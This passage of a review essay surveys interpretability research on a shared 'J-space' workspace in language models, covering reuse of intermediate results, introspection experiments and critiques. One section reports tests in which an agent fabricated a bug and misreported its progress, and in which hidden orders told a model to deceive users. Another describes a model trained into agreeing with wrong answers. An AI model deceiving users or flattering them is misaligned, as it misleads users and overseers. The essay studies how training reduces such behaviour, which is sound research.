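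The clearest published comparison by size is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models translations of the same passages and counted how many internal features were active in more than one language. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier research in which multilingual features were concentrated in the middle layers, more strongly in larger models.

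The larger Claude model shared more representations than the smaller one, which counts against the idea that networks share mainly because they lack room. Driscoll and colleagues reached the same conclusion when their much larger recurrent networks still reused parts. The larger Claude model may also have been trained on more or better multilingual text, so the comparison doesn't show whether size caused the difference.

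Overlapping features don't establish that a model uses them in the same way in each language. Experiments that swap internal patterns give stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues changed a Chinese answer by swapping the patterns corresponding to English words, which shows that at least some of the computation behind the answer could use an English-aligned representation. Wu and colleagues have proposed a general account of such results, the *semantic hub hypothesis*. They argue that a language model brings inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, even across different languages or forms such as text and code, and that the model's dominant language shapes this common space.

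A hub organised around English would be shared but not neutral between languages. Concepts with a convenient English word might pass through it more easily than others. The J-lens could exaggerate this bias, because it can only label a pattern with tokens from the vocabulary, and a tokenizer built mostly from English text gives many English words their own token.

Some representations also remain specific to a language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the internal patterns representing a model's assistant character differ between languages. Tone and manners vary between languages, so a single pattern might work poorly across them. Sharing is most useful for content that stays the same in translation, such as the number of legs on a spider.

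### Similar networks are not necessarily integrated

Researchers also call representations "shared" when separate networks represent the same things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues made this idea prominent in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when one is trained on text and another on images, because they all model the same world.

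Convergence between networks and sharing within one can occur separately. Suppose two networks each use one representation of animals for questions about diet and another for questions about habitat. If both representations match across the networks, the networks are very similar, but neither has a common format for both kinds of question. Now suppose each network uses a single representation for every question, but the two networks encode "spider" in different directions. Each has a shared format, although copying a vector from one network into the other wouldn't work.

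Similarity measures differ in how they treat such changes of direction. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, at five sizes and 29 points in training. Its main measure tests whether the individual axes of the two networks match better than randomly rotated ones would. A separate control is unaffected by rotation and compares only which inputs each network represents similarly. Matching axes would show that the two networks had learned some of the same coordinates, but neither measure tests how many operations inside a network read them.

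Convergence is relevant to the claim that learning systems tend to develop a workspace. The networks would have to share an organisation, such as writing intermediate results in one format, but they could use different directions to do so. The similar pattern of synergy across four model families is a modest example. However, those models all learned from large amounts of human text and have broadly similar designs, and either could explain the similarity.

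### An experiment that would separate the causes

Companies that build larger models usually change the data and training too, and each change could affect sharing for a different reason. Wider layers leave more room for separate copies of the same representation. Extra layers give the model more chances to use an intermediate result after computing it. More text brings new combinations of facts. Longer training gives weight decay time to remove memorised answers, as seems to have happened in Wang and colleagues' networks.

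Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they make fewer errors than smaller models even after training on the same text for the same number of steps. Researchers would need to compare models both after equal training and at equal loss.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the J-lens favours what they call coherent features, which are directions whose effects grow consistently as a network processes them. They could predictably change how strongly the lens responded by changing a task's parameters. So if a larger model or a different task produced a stronger J-lens response, researchers would still have to check whether more operations used the same representation.

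A suitable experiment could train small transformers on facts about invented people, which would limit the computing needed. The networks would have three different widths but the same number of layers, and would learn facts about either 2,000 or 20,000 people. In one version of the training data, two-hop questions would combine each fact with many others, while in the other they would combine it with only the same few. Every fact and every type of question would appear equally often in both versions. With three random starts for each combination, this would take 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 training runs, and saved checkpoints would show the effect of training length.

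To measure sharing, the researchers would find the pattern for a person from questions about that person's employer alone. They would then swap it in questions about birthplace, language, spouse and other facts, and count how many kinds of answer changed together. They would include only questions the network could already answer, and would use a separate set of questions to choose the strength of the swap for each network. Repeating the test with a J-lens refitted at every checkpoint would show whether the lens was misleading.

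The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause of sharing | Wider network, at equal loss | More varied combinations | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to reuse and chain facts | Little change | More sharing at every width | More sharing, mainly with varied combinations |
| Shortage of room | Less sharing | More sharing, mainly in narrow networks | More sharing as room runs out |
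| Network design or the need to output words | Little change | Little change | Similar changes with both kinds of data |

The most useful case would be a wide network with enough capacity to memorise every answer. If it developed a common format when the combinations varied but not when they were fixed, neither limited capacity nor the architecture could explain the difference. A second set of runs could vary the number of layers, since a network that is too shallow may be unable to use an intermediate result however strongly training rewards doing so.

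## Whether answering questions about itself shapes a model's shared representation

Those training runs would test chaining and reuse, but not the third proposed demand, answering questions about the model's own processing. Ordinary training seldom rewards accurate answers to such questions, so theory gives little reason to expect this demand to produce a shared format. Claude's reports about itself could still draw on a format that other demands produced, and training a model to reflect could change what that format contains.

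### How Claude reports what it is thinking of

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, and Claude said soccer. When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. In tests across 14 categories, similar swaps reliably moved the new item from outside the top ten of Claude's possible answers towards the top.

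This result is unsurprising, because the J-lens selects directions that make the model more likely to say a word. The researchers therefore built a representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded Claude's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. The J-space part moved the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves and 5% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space, the remainder had no effect.

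The J-space part still had a built-in advantage, because the split uses directions that favour saying particular words. But a similar split gave a similar result for two-hop questions, where Claude never had to say the intermediate concept. Reporting and silent reasoning therefore seem to use much the same format, as expected from the counting argument.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity. They began its reply with a claim to have detected one and left Claude to name it. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, Claude named lightning, but only at the right point in the reply. The vector had made the concept available for a later question without forcing Claude to say it immediately.

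Claude's report of the injected concept depended on the small set of attention heads that spread J-space content between positions. With those heads disabled, the rate at which Claude named the concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Some loss was inevitable, because information in the user's message can reach the reply only through attention. The result is still informative because disabling the same number of random heads caused no fall and, as found earlier, disabling the selected heads hardly disturbed Claude's predictions of ordinary text.

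### Noticing that something is there

The researchers had already written that Claude detected a thought, so the experiment tested only whether Claude could name it. Lindsey, who also worked on the J-space paper, had set a harder test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first posted in October 2025. Lindsey injected patterns for 50 randomly chosen words and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said that a thought was present before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer what happened from its own text.

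At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Opus 4 also did well, but success among the other Claude models was not closely related to general ability. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests did better than the released versions, while others often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

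Lindsey tested whether an injected pattern makes a model more likely to say yes in general by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. Claude might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the injected word. In a version of the experiment where Claude could discuss any concept after answering no, it still detected 18% of the injections.

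One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a situation where self-knowledge would be useful. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's reply, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude called the word an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activity before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on Claude's earlier internal state.

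Other researchers have since reproduced the detection result in open models, but their work suggests that detecting a thought and identifying it are largely separate abilities. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma3-27B. Different injected concepts activated different features soon after the injection, but these all suppressed the same later features, which normally make the model answer no. Naming the concept relied mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

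Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same division in the models' mistakes. Their models could often tell that something unusual had happened but not identify it, and guessed common words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found traces of detection in the probabilities that open models gave to possible answers, even when their answers denied any injection. It also describes a study in which models could not reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the input text. Detection would then be a general response to anything odd, which is a much weaker ability than inspecting one's own thoughts.

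Answering yes is also weak evidence of a shared format, because a model needs only a signal that its activity is abnormal, and that signal can omit the content. Naming the concept is better evidence, because the part of the model that produces words has to decode the injected pattern correctly.

An independent test on Llama-3.3-70B supports the link between naming and the J-space. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, Pranav Viswanath split concept patterns into a J-space part and a remainder, as the Anthropic researchers had, and injected each separately. Llama could report the J-space part but never named the remainder. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text, identified the remainder almost perfectly. When Viswanath combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, Llama named only the concept in the J-space part.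 Allowing more J-lens vectors into the J-space part made concepts steadily easier for Llama to report, so there was no sharp boundary between what it could and couldn't report.

### When Claude's account is wrong

A model that can name some of its current contents may still be wrong about how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, which had little in common with its actual computation.

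The J-space experiments suggest why a model might be able to report its results but not its procedures. In the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, only the result of the first addition seemed to enter the J-space. If the same is true of 36 + 59, a part of the model that reads the J-space would have access to 95 but not to the method that produced it. The model would then have to describe the method using something it had learned from text. The findings on the two problems come from different Claude models, so this explanation is a guess.

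Dehaene and Naccache point out that human introspection is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often invent reasons for choices they made in other ways. They think Claude's J-space may have the same limitation, but add that there is still little evidence for this.

The content of the J-space can also conflict with the rest of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout. They also used activity outside the J-space to measure whether the code was Python. Across this and three similar tests, telling Claude to imagine a property moved such measures by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved them by three to six. A report based on the J-space could therefore accurately describe what Claude was imagining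 but misdescribe how it had processed the text.

Claude's descriptions of its own experience are even weaker evidence that it inspects itself. Removing the strongest J-space patterns made these descriptions more detached and mechanical. It had the same effect when Claude described how another person might feel on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience in general.

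These results suggest that Claude has very little privileged self-knowledge, meaning knowledge about itself that an observer could not get from its text alone. Even in the most favourable version of Lindsey's test, Opus 4.1 failed four times out of five. Training can still improve some kinds of self-description. A LessWrong post on the CHIVE project describes models that learned to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and to propose causes for what they did. The training also helped on datasets the researchers had held out. But a model could learn to predict its own behaviour from general patterns in how models behave, so better predictions don't show that it has learned to read its internal state.

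### What post-training adds

Training to answer as an assistant can't have created the J-space, because the base model already has one. But the ability to tell when someone has injected a thought seems to come from post-training. Lindsey found that base models reported injected thoughts about as readily without an injection as with one. Macar and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 42.3% and a detection rate of about 40% in Gemma's base model.

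To find the stage at which the ability appears, they tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. The one that had learned to imitate example answers could not distinguish trials with injections from trials without them. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To test whether DPO was responsible, Macar and colleagues gave the imitation-trained model different kinds of further training. They scored each version as

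net detection = P(says yes | injection) − P(says yes | no injection)

| Further training | Net detection, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Detection therefore depended on the contrast between better and worse answers, since imitating the better ones did not help. The subject of the answers mattered much less, because preference pairs from any single subject area produced at least some net detection, and leaving out any one area did not remove it. So even this ability does not seem to need training on questions about the model itself. The ability is also modest, as the DPO version both detected and correctly named the concept in only 7% of trials with an injection.

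Post-training can also hide what a model can report. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that leads it to refuse requests. At the injection strength they used, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect the model had learned to deny having thoughts in the same way it had learned to decline other requests.

Post-training adds what look like comments on Claude's own behaviour to the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues told the base and post-trained models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept still appeared in both models' readouts. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials in the post-trained model, compared with 17% in the base model, and "damn" appeared on 82%, compared with 30%. None of these words appeared in either model's readouts when the models were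 told to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the post-trained model noticed its failure, because they did not show that the failure caused the words to appear. An order not to think about something might evoke the idea of failure whether or not the attempt succeeds. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones would help to settle this, but these prompts produced hardly any successes.

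Another test is less open to this objection because its prompt did not forbid anything. The researchers asked Claude to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared in the readout, much more strongly than in the base model or when the reply picked Claude's preferred option. Post-training had added this sign of conflict to the J-space, but it rarely appeared in the text. Claude went on to argue for the imposed choice in 88% of cases.

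### Training on reflections that nobody requests

All these comparisons are of the J-space after training has changed many things at once. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a more direct intervention, *counterfactual reflection training*, which trains a model only on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect. If Claude reasons silently with the same patterns it uses for speech, this training should also change what it does when nobody interrupts it.

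Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments and had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each one up to a randomly chosen turn, where they inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a suitable answer, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to give the same answer without the principles. Only the words of the answer counted towards the loss, so the training included no examples of the task done more honestly.

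The researchers tested the result in two settings, without asking for a reflection in either. In one, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. In the other, the model played a professional, such as a medical consultant, whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Another language model graded the replies from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (active deception).

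Reflection training made the replies much more honest. It also brought words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" into the J-lens readout while the model was still reading the prompt. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers took both the original and the retrained model and removed the patterns related to ethics or reflection that had increased most (176 for the fabricated bugs and 63 for the hidden orders).

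| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Retrained model | Original, patterns removed | Retrained, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden orders to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the fabricated bugs test, removing the patterns reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all the improvement depended on them. In the hidden orders test, removing them reduced the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement must have come from J-space patterns outside the researchers' list or from changes the lens does not detect. The fabricated bugs test is better evidence that the training worked through the J-space, although it used only 27 transcripts.

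A small independent experiment suggests that the method can make a model dispute correct answers more often. *Inoculate or reflect* describes a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to praise users' answers to arithmetic problems and agreed with 52% of the wrong ones. Further training on reflections reduced this to 1.8%, but the model then disputed 54% of correct answers, compared with 13% for the untrained model. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and its version of the training differed from Anthropic's, so the side effect may not be general.

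Counterfactual reflection training is good causal evidence that learning to say something can change how a model acts when it isn't saying it. It has two weaknesses as a test of the third demand. First, the questions were about what the model ought to do, and a good answer did not have to describe anything happening inside it. Second, Haiku already had a J-space before this training. The training changed which concepts entered the J-space in certain situations, but the researchers did not test whether more of the model's operations could read those concepts afterwards.

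Macar and colleagues came closer to training self-report itself, and their result also suggests that such training uses representations a model already has. They trained a single vector to improve the model's answers about injected thoughts, and added it to the model's activity in the same way for every injected concept. Detection rose by 75 percentage points on concepts not in the training set, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. Because the vector is the same for every concept, it cannot supply a new pattern for each one, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to detect them.

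## Replications on open models and rival explanations

Most of the evidence about the J-space comes from Claude, whose weights are private, so researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on it. They can apply the J-lens to open models with code that Anthropic released. Their results agree with the Claude experiments on some points, but not on several that matter for chaining. Even the results that agree might have causes other than the demands of training.

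### A partial replication on Qwen

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review an advance draft of the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda describes repeating several experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
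| Changing which item the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping an intermediate in another language | Worked |
| Prompts containing typos | Worked |
| Word association | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer had more |
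| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about chaining. If Qwen identifies France first and then looks up its capital, swapping France for China should work better than swapping Paris for Beijing at some layers. Nanda's team found that swapping the answer worked better at every layer.

Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that their answers were too closely related to the intermediates. Suppose the direction for each capital is roughly the direction for its country plus a common "capital city" direction, c:

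v_Paris ≈ v_France + c

v_Beijing ≈ v_China + c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

v_Beijing − v_Paris ≈ v_China − v_France

Swapping the countries would then push the activation in the same direction as swapping the capitals, and the model could answer "Beijing" without looking anything up. Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude, where swapping the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. The explanation also can't easily account for why inserting 63 at two stages of one arithmetic problem led Claude to two different answers. Qwen failed the arithmetic test, so Nanda's replication provides no arithmetic evidence against this explanation for an open model.

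Nanda says the two failures could be due to mistakes in the experiments or to Qwen being a weaker model. The lens is a less likely cause. The team fitted it to only 25 passages, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted to as few as 10 passages outperformed the older methods on Claude.

The two groups also measured success differently. Gurnee and colleagues counted a swap as successful if the new answer became the model's first choice, while Nanda's team measured how much the new answer's probability rose. A swap that raised the probability from 1% to 20% would look effective on the second measure but could still fail on the first. Nanda's team also had to write new questions that Qwen could answer. Since the model, the questions and the scoring all changed, we can't tell which caused the disagreements.

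Nanda is nevertheless convinced by the central claim that models store intermediate results in some kind of "cognitive space" that the J-lens partly reveals. Nanda reports needing little persuading, having already suspected that such a space existed. Nanda is more doubtful about the finer details, such as the arrangement of layers, and warns that some may not hold in other models.

Other reproductions are less thorough. Nanda's team fitted a lens to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using only four passages, and got reasonable scores but didn't check them closely. A reader of the review describes related work that calculates an exact linear map from input to output for each prompt in Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. That map changes with the prompt, so it can't show that a concept has the same direction in different contexts.

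Nanda doesn't report repeating the France-to-China swaps, the most direct test of a shared format. For open models, the best evidence that layers share a format still comes from older methods, such as the transplants by Biran and colleagues and by Variengien and Winsor.

### Missing blocks of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divided Sonnet 4.5 into an early block of layers, a long middle block and a short late one. They call these sensory, workspace and motor layers, and part of the evidence is a comparison of the J-lens vectors at different depths. For each layer, they made a table of how similar each token's vector was to every other token's. They then compared the tables for each pair of layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in its simplest form is

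CKA(ℓ, m) = ⟨G_ℓ, G_m⟩ / (‖G_ℓ‖ · ‖G_m‖)

G_ℓ is the centred table for layer ℓ, with its row and column averages removed. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the double bars give the overall size of a table. A score of 1 means the tokens have the same pattern of similarities in both layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the scores formed three fairly distinct squares.

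Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that open models don't have this structure. Hoel cites plots by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who seems to have run Anthropic's code on open models of various sizes. Some of the plots show no sharp blocks and others show too many. Hoel says this was not an exact replication and avoids relying on it too heavily. Nanda's result was in between, with four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, two or three of them in the middle layers.

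Hoel sees this as a serious problem because many of the open models can also reason in several steps and can be hard to distinguish from Claude in conversation. If they have the same abilities without the three blocks, the blocks can't be necessary for those abilities.

The results conflict less than they appear to in the plots. Gurnee and colleagues write that the transitions are more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the larger ones. They also plotted only 25 evenly spaced layers, which they say exaggerates the sharpness. A change that takes three layers looks like a single step if the plot includes only every fourth layer. Nanda and Hoel also judged the blocks by eye, and nobody has set a threshold for how sharp a boundary must be.

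CKA also doesn't measure whether components share a format. If every token's direction rotated in the same way between two layers, the tables would be identical and CKA would be 1, but a component that could read the first set of directions might be unable to read the second. The format could also drift steadily with depth, leaving no visible blocks, while many components at each depth read the same pattern. The open-model plots are therefore good evidence that not every language model has a workspace with clear boundaries, but they don't help much in determining whether several operations use one representation.

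### Does the architecture explain the sharing?

A vector that one layer of a transformer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, regardless of what the model has learned. A pattern that makes the final layer produce "spider" will therefore tend to do the same when it is present in earlier layers. Some of what the J-lens finds must come from this design, and the test on the untrained Olmo 3 model confirmed this.

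If the stream preserved the output's format, however, a word should have nearly the same direction at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's J-lens vector with the direction that produces the token at the final layer. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the two were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity then rose to around 0.7 between about layers 38 and 58. The lens is least reliable in early layers, so measurement error may explain some of this change, but the change still suggests that the model has to convert information into the format.

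Experiments that keep the design fixed are more convincing. He and Wu's two matched networks learned to send different kinds of message, and Johnston and Fusi's networks formed a general code only when their tasks had a common structure. All of these networks had the shared channel, and their training data determined how they used it.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude's initial design has no separation between specialised modules and a workspace, and that nothing in training explicitly promotes one. They conclude that the separation appeared "precisely because it is functionally useful for flexible planning". These observations are a fair reply to the architectural explanation, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a separation that arose as a side effect of training would also be absent at the start and present at the end.

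The architectural explanation is compatible with capability pressure. A common channel makes sharing easy, so even a modest advantage from reuse might be enough to produce it. Architecture would replace capability pressure as the explanation only if otherwise identical models reused intermediate results to the same extent regardless of how much their training data required them to combine facts.

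### Does the need to produce words explain the format?

Gurnee and colleagues themselves suggest that the J-space may consist of word-like patterns because a language model can only produce words. Whatever the model computes eventually has to affect its choice of a token. If intermediate results are already in a format close to the vocabulary, later layers have little to translate. The inputs are also mostly words, so the same format can work for both input and output. People, by contrast, have to translate between sensory information and movements, which need very different representations.

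Nanda describes how training could produce such a format. Many parts of a model might benefit from sharing one direction that stands for "basketball", for example to continue an article about Michael Jordan. Any direction would do if they all used it. Each training example involves only a few of these parts and might strengthen a fairly arbitrary direction. Over many examples, these arbitrary changes tend to cancel out, but training keeps slightly strengthening the direction that makes the model output "basketball", because the word is often a plausible continuation.

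Under this hypothesis, the two explanations are compatible. The advantage of reuse would explain why the parts settle on a common direction, and the need to produce words would explain which one. Nanda adds that a concept that only one circuit produces and only one other reads may never adopt the common direction.

The best evidence for the output explanation is that the logit lens, which treats middle layers as if they already used the final layer's format, recovers many of the same concepts as the J-lens. Claude's use of English patterns to answer a question in Chinese also fits this explanation, since much of its training text is in English. Nanda is cautious about that result, because equivalent words in two languages probably have similar vectors. English tokens might also reach the top of the readout more often simply because their output vectors are larger.

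Qwen is an unusual example of how the vocabulary affects what researchers can see. Its tokenizer has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found these tokens in the readout when Qwen was processing puns, crossword clues, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. When the team pushed Qwen's activity away from these tokens, the model was less likely to identify the kind of text it was given. For example, the altered model responded to the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice.

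Nanda calls this finding preliminary. The team chose the prompts by hand, and removing the patterns, rather than pushing against them, had little effect. If the finding holds up, Qwen has a pattern for a kind of processing, as well as patterns for facts and objects. Claude might have a similar pattern that the J-lens can't label because no single English token describes it.

A stronger version of the output explanation would compete with capability pressure. It holds that the patterns only prepare the model to say particular words, and that other operations don't particularly need to use them. The swaps in Claude count against this. Replacing "spider" with "ant" made Claude say "6", the result of a further operation on the ant, rather than "ant". Numbers also appeared in the readout when Claude had to give only the first letter of a line's length. In small networks too, a shared code need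 not resemble the outputs. Johnston and Fusi's networks could answer only yes or no, yet they developed a common code for the five variables behind the questions.

Gurnee and colleagues use the output explanation to predict that language models that can also generate images could develop a visual part of their workspace. To test this, researchers would have to show that several operations use the same visual pattern, preferably including some that produce text, such as answering a question about the layout of a room. Finding visual information inside such a model would not be enough, since the model needs some to draw anything.

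### Does the lens find only what it looks for?

Hoel's main objection is to the method. The J-lens is designed to find information that the model is likely to report, so researchers learn little when they discover that this information affects the model's reports. Hoel explains the evidence for broadcast in the same way, since later layers are more likely to use information that strongly affects the output.

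Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long view the paper much more favourably but share part of this concern. They note that the lens should tend to find directions with large effects inside the model, even if each direction produces its effect through a different mechanism.

The objection is largely right about the simplest results, such as making Claude report rugby instead of soccer. It is weaker for the two-hop questions. For those, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of the intermediate answer without the lens and found that the part inside the J-space had the most effect. They did use the lens to divide the representation, so they may have put its most influential directions into that part. But a strong influence is not enough to produce the right new answer when the pattern for one country replaces another, because later layers also have to treat the new pattern as that country.

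Both sides cite the logit lens. Hoel points out that it measures readiness to report even more directly than the J-lens, and that Gurnee and colleagues admit it captures much of the same structure. They see the agreement between the two lenses as a sign that the structure doesn't depend on the details of their method. Both points are reasonable, but two methods based on the model's output can't show that the structure exists independently of that output.

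The differences between the methods are more informative. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token and the J-lens the worst. Yet on two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. Swaps with the J-lens also produced the expected new answer substantially more often in all three sizes of Claude. If closeness to the output were all that mattered, the best predictor should also have given the best directions for changing Claude's reasoning. The removal result is partly built in, because the J-lens selects directions for their causal effect. The swap result is harder to explain that way, because a swap counts only if it leads to one particular answer.

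In Viswanath's experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the part of a concept that the model couldn't report still influenced its behaviour. The J-space therefore captured what the model could report, but not everything it could use. This result fits Hoel's interpretation better than the two-hop results do. The difference may depend on the task, since steering a model's general behaviour doesn't require it to look up a specific fact.

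Gurnee and colleagues also made some measurements without the lens, including the test with mixtures of two countries and the interventions that confirmed the order of the arithmetic steps. Both matched the lens results on which layers were involved. Janiak and colleagues, whom they cite, had found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other models. Nanda found the arithmetic result persuasive because it rules out many ways the lens could have produced a spurious result.

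Hoel replies that a model has to resolve an ambiguous input to one interpretation at some point, so seeing this happen is unsurprising. That is a fair criticism of the country test as evidence for a workspace, because the test shows where Claude settles on a country but not how many operations then use it. The arithmetic result is more useful because each intermediate value affected the answer at the stage where the calculation needed it.

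This objection doesn't propose another cause of sharing. If it were entirely correct, the capability-pressure explanation would lose much of its support from Claude, but the evidence from smaller networks would be unaffected, because Driscoll and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and He and Wu all found reusable intermediate results without using a J-lens.

### Whether to call it a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims that can be confused when people use the phrase "global workspace". The weakest is that a model has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and use flexibly. The second is that these representations form a *privileged stream*, which is also unified, meaning that its contents affect one another and depend on common mechanisms. The strongest is that this stream also meets the conditions of global workspace theory, making it a workspace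 in the full sense. They think the paper gives strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a stream.

Some of the evidence for a stream comes from attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads that did this best, but any set of directions would have a best 1%. They therefore repeated the selection after rotating all the J-lens vectors together, which changes their directions but preserves the relations between them. The best heads for the rotated vectors were much worse at copying them, so some heads do seem to be specialised for the real ones. Butlin and colleagues remain unconvinced because the scores are averages, so a head could score highly by copying some parts of the J-space very well without copying the rest.

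The table compares the evidence with the conditions that they take from global workspace theory.

| Condition | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules work in parallel | Not shown; there may be many circuits of varying complexity instead |
| The workspace has limited capacity | Only a few unrelated ideas appear at once, but the lens may miss others |
| Its contents reach every module | Many components respond to them, but perhaps not all |
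| Its current contents influence what enters next | Earlier steps affect later ones, but the entry mechanism is unknown |

Dehaene and Naccache consider the model's lack of recurrence a key difference from the brain, where loops can keep a thought active. They accept that successive layers can partly substitute for a loop, and that the model also receives the words it has written as input. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers, because a loop is equivalent to a series of layers that all use the same weights.

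Dehaene and Naccache also wrote in their first draft that ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, "remains to be fully demonstrated". The country mixtures later supplied part of the missing evidence. But ignition is competitive in their theory, so one item should make it harder for another to enter, and the interference in Claude was mild.

They suggested another test, based on research showing that people and animals can learn to link two events separated by a gap only if they are aware of the first. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted it by giving Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last (for example, "violin" determined "river"), with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but did not affect its performance on sequences with no gap.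 Claude shouldn't need the J-space just to remember the first word, because attention can retrieve it at any distance. Perhaps it needs the J-space to work out which of the earlier words matters.

A commenter on Hoel's essay, who identifies as an AI researcher, argues that the word "workspace" adds nothing. The commenter says any network that has to chain steps efficiently should develop reusable intermediate results, and that the paper describes an ordinary case of this. This accepts something close to capability pressure and rejects only the comparison with the brain. The comparison has still been useful, because it led researchers to test ambiguous inputs and gaps between words, which they might not otherwise have tried.

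Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison and usually uses the term "working memory". The term doesn't imply separate modules or consciousness, but it is imperfect because human working memory has to keep information active from one moment to the next, while a transformer can leave a result at an earlier position and retrieve it through attention. The J-space seems to serve mainly for using information and only partly for storing it.

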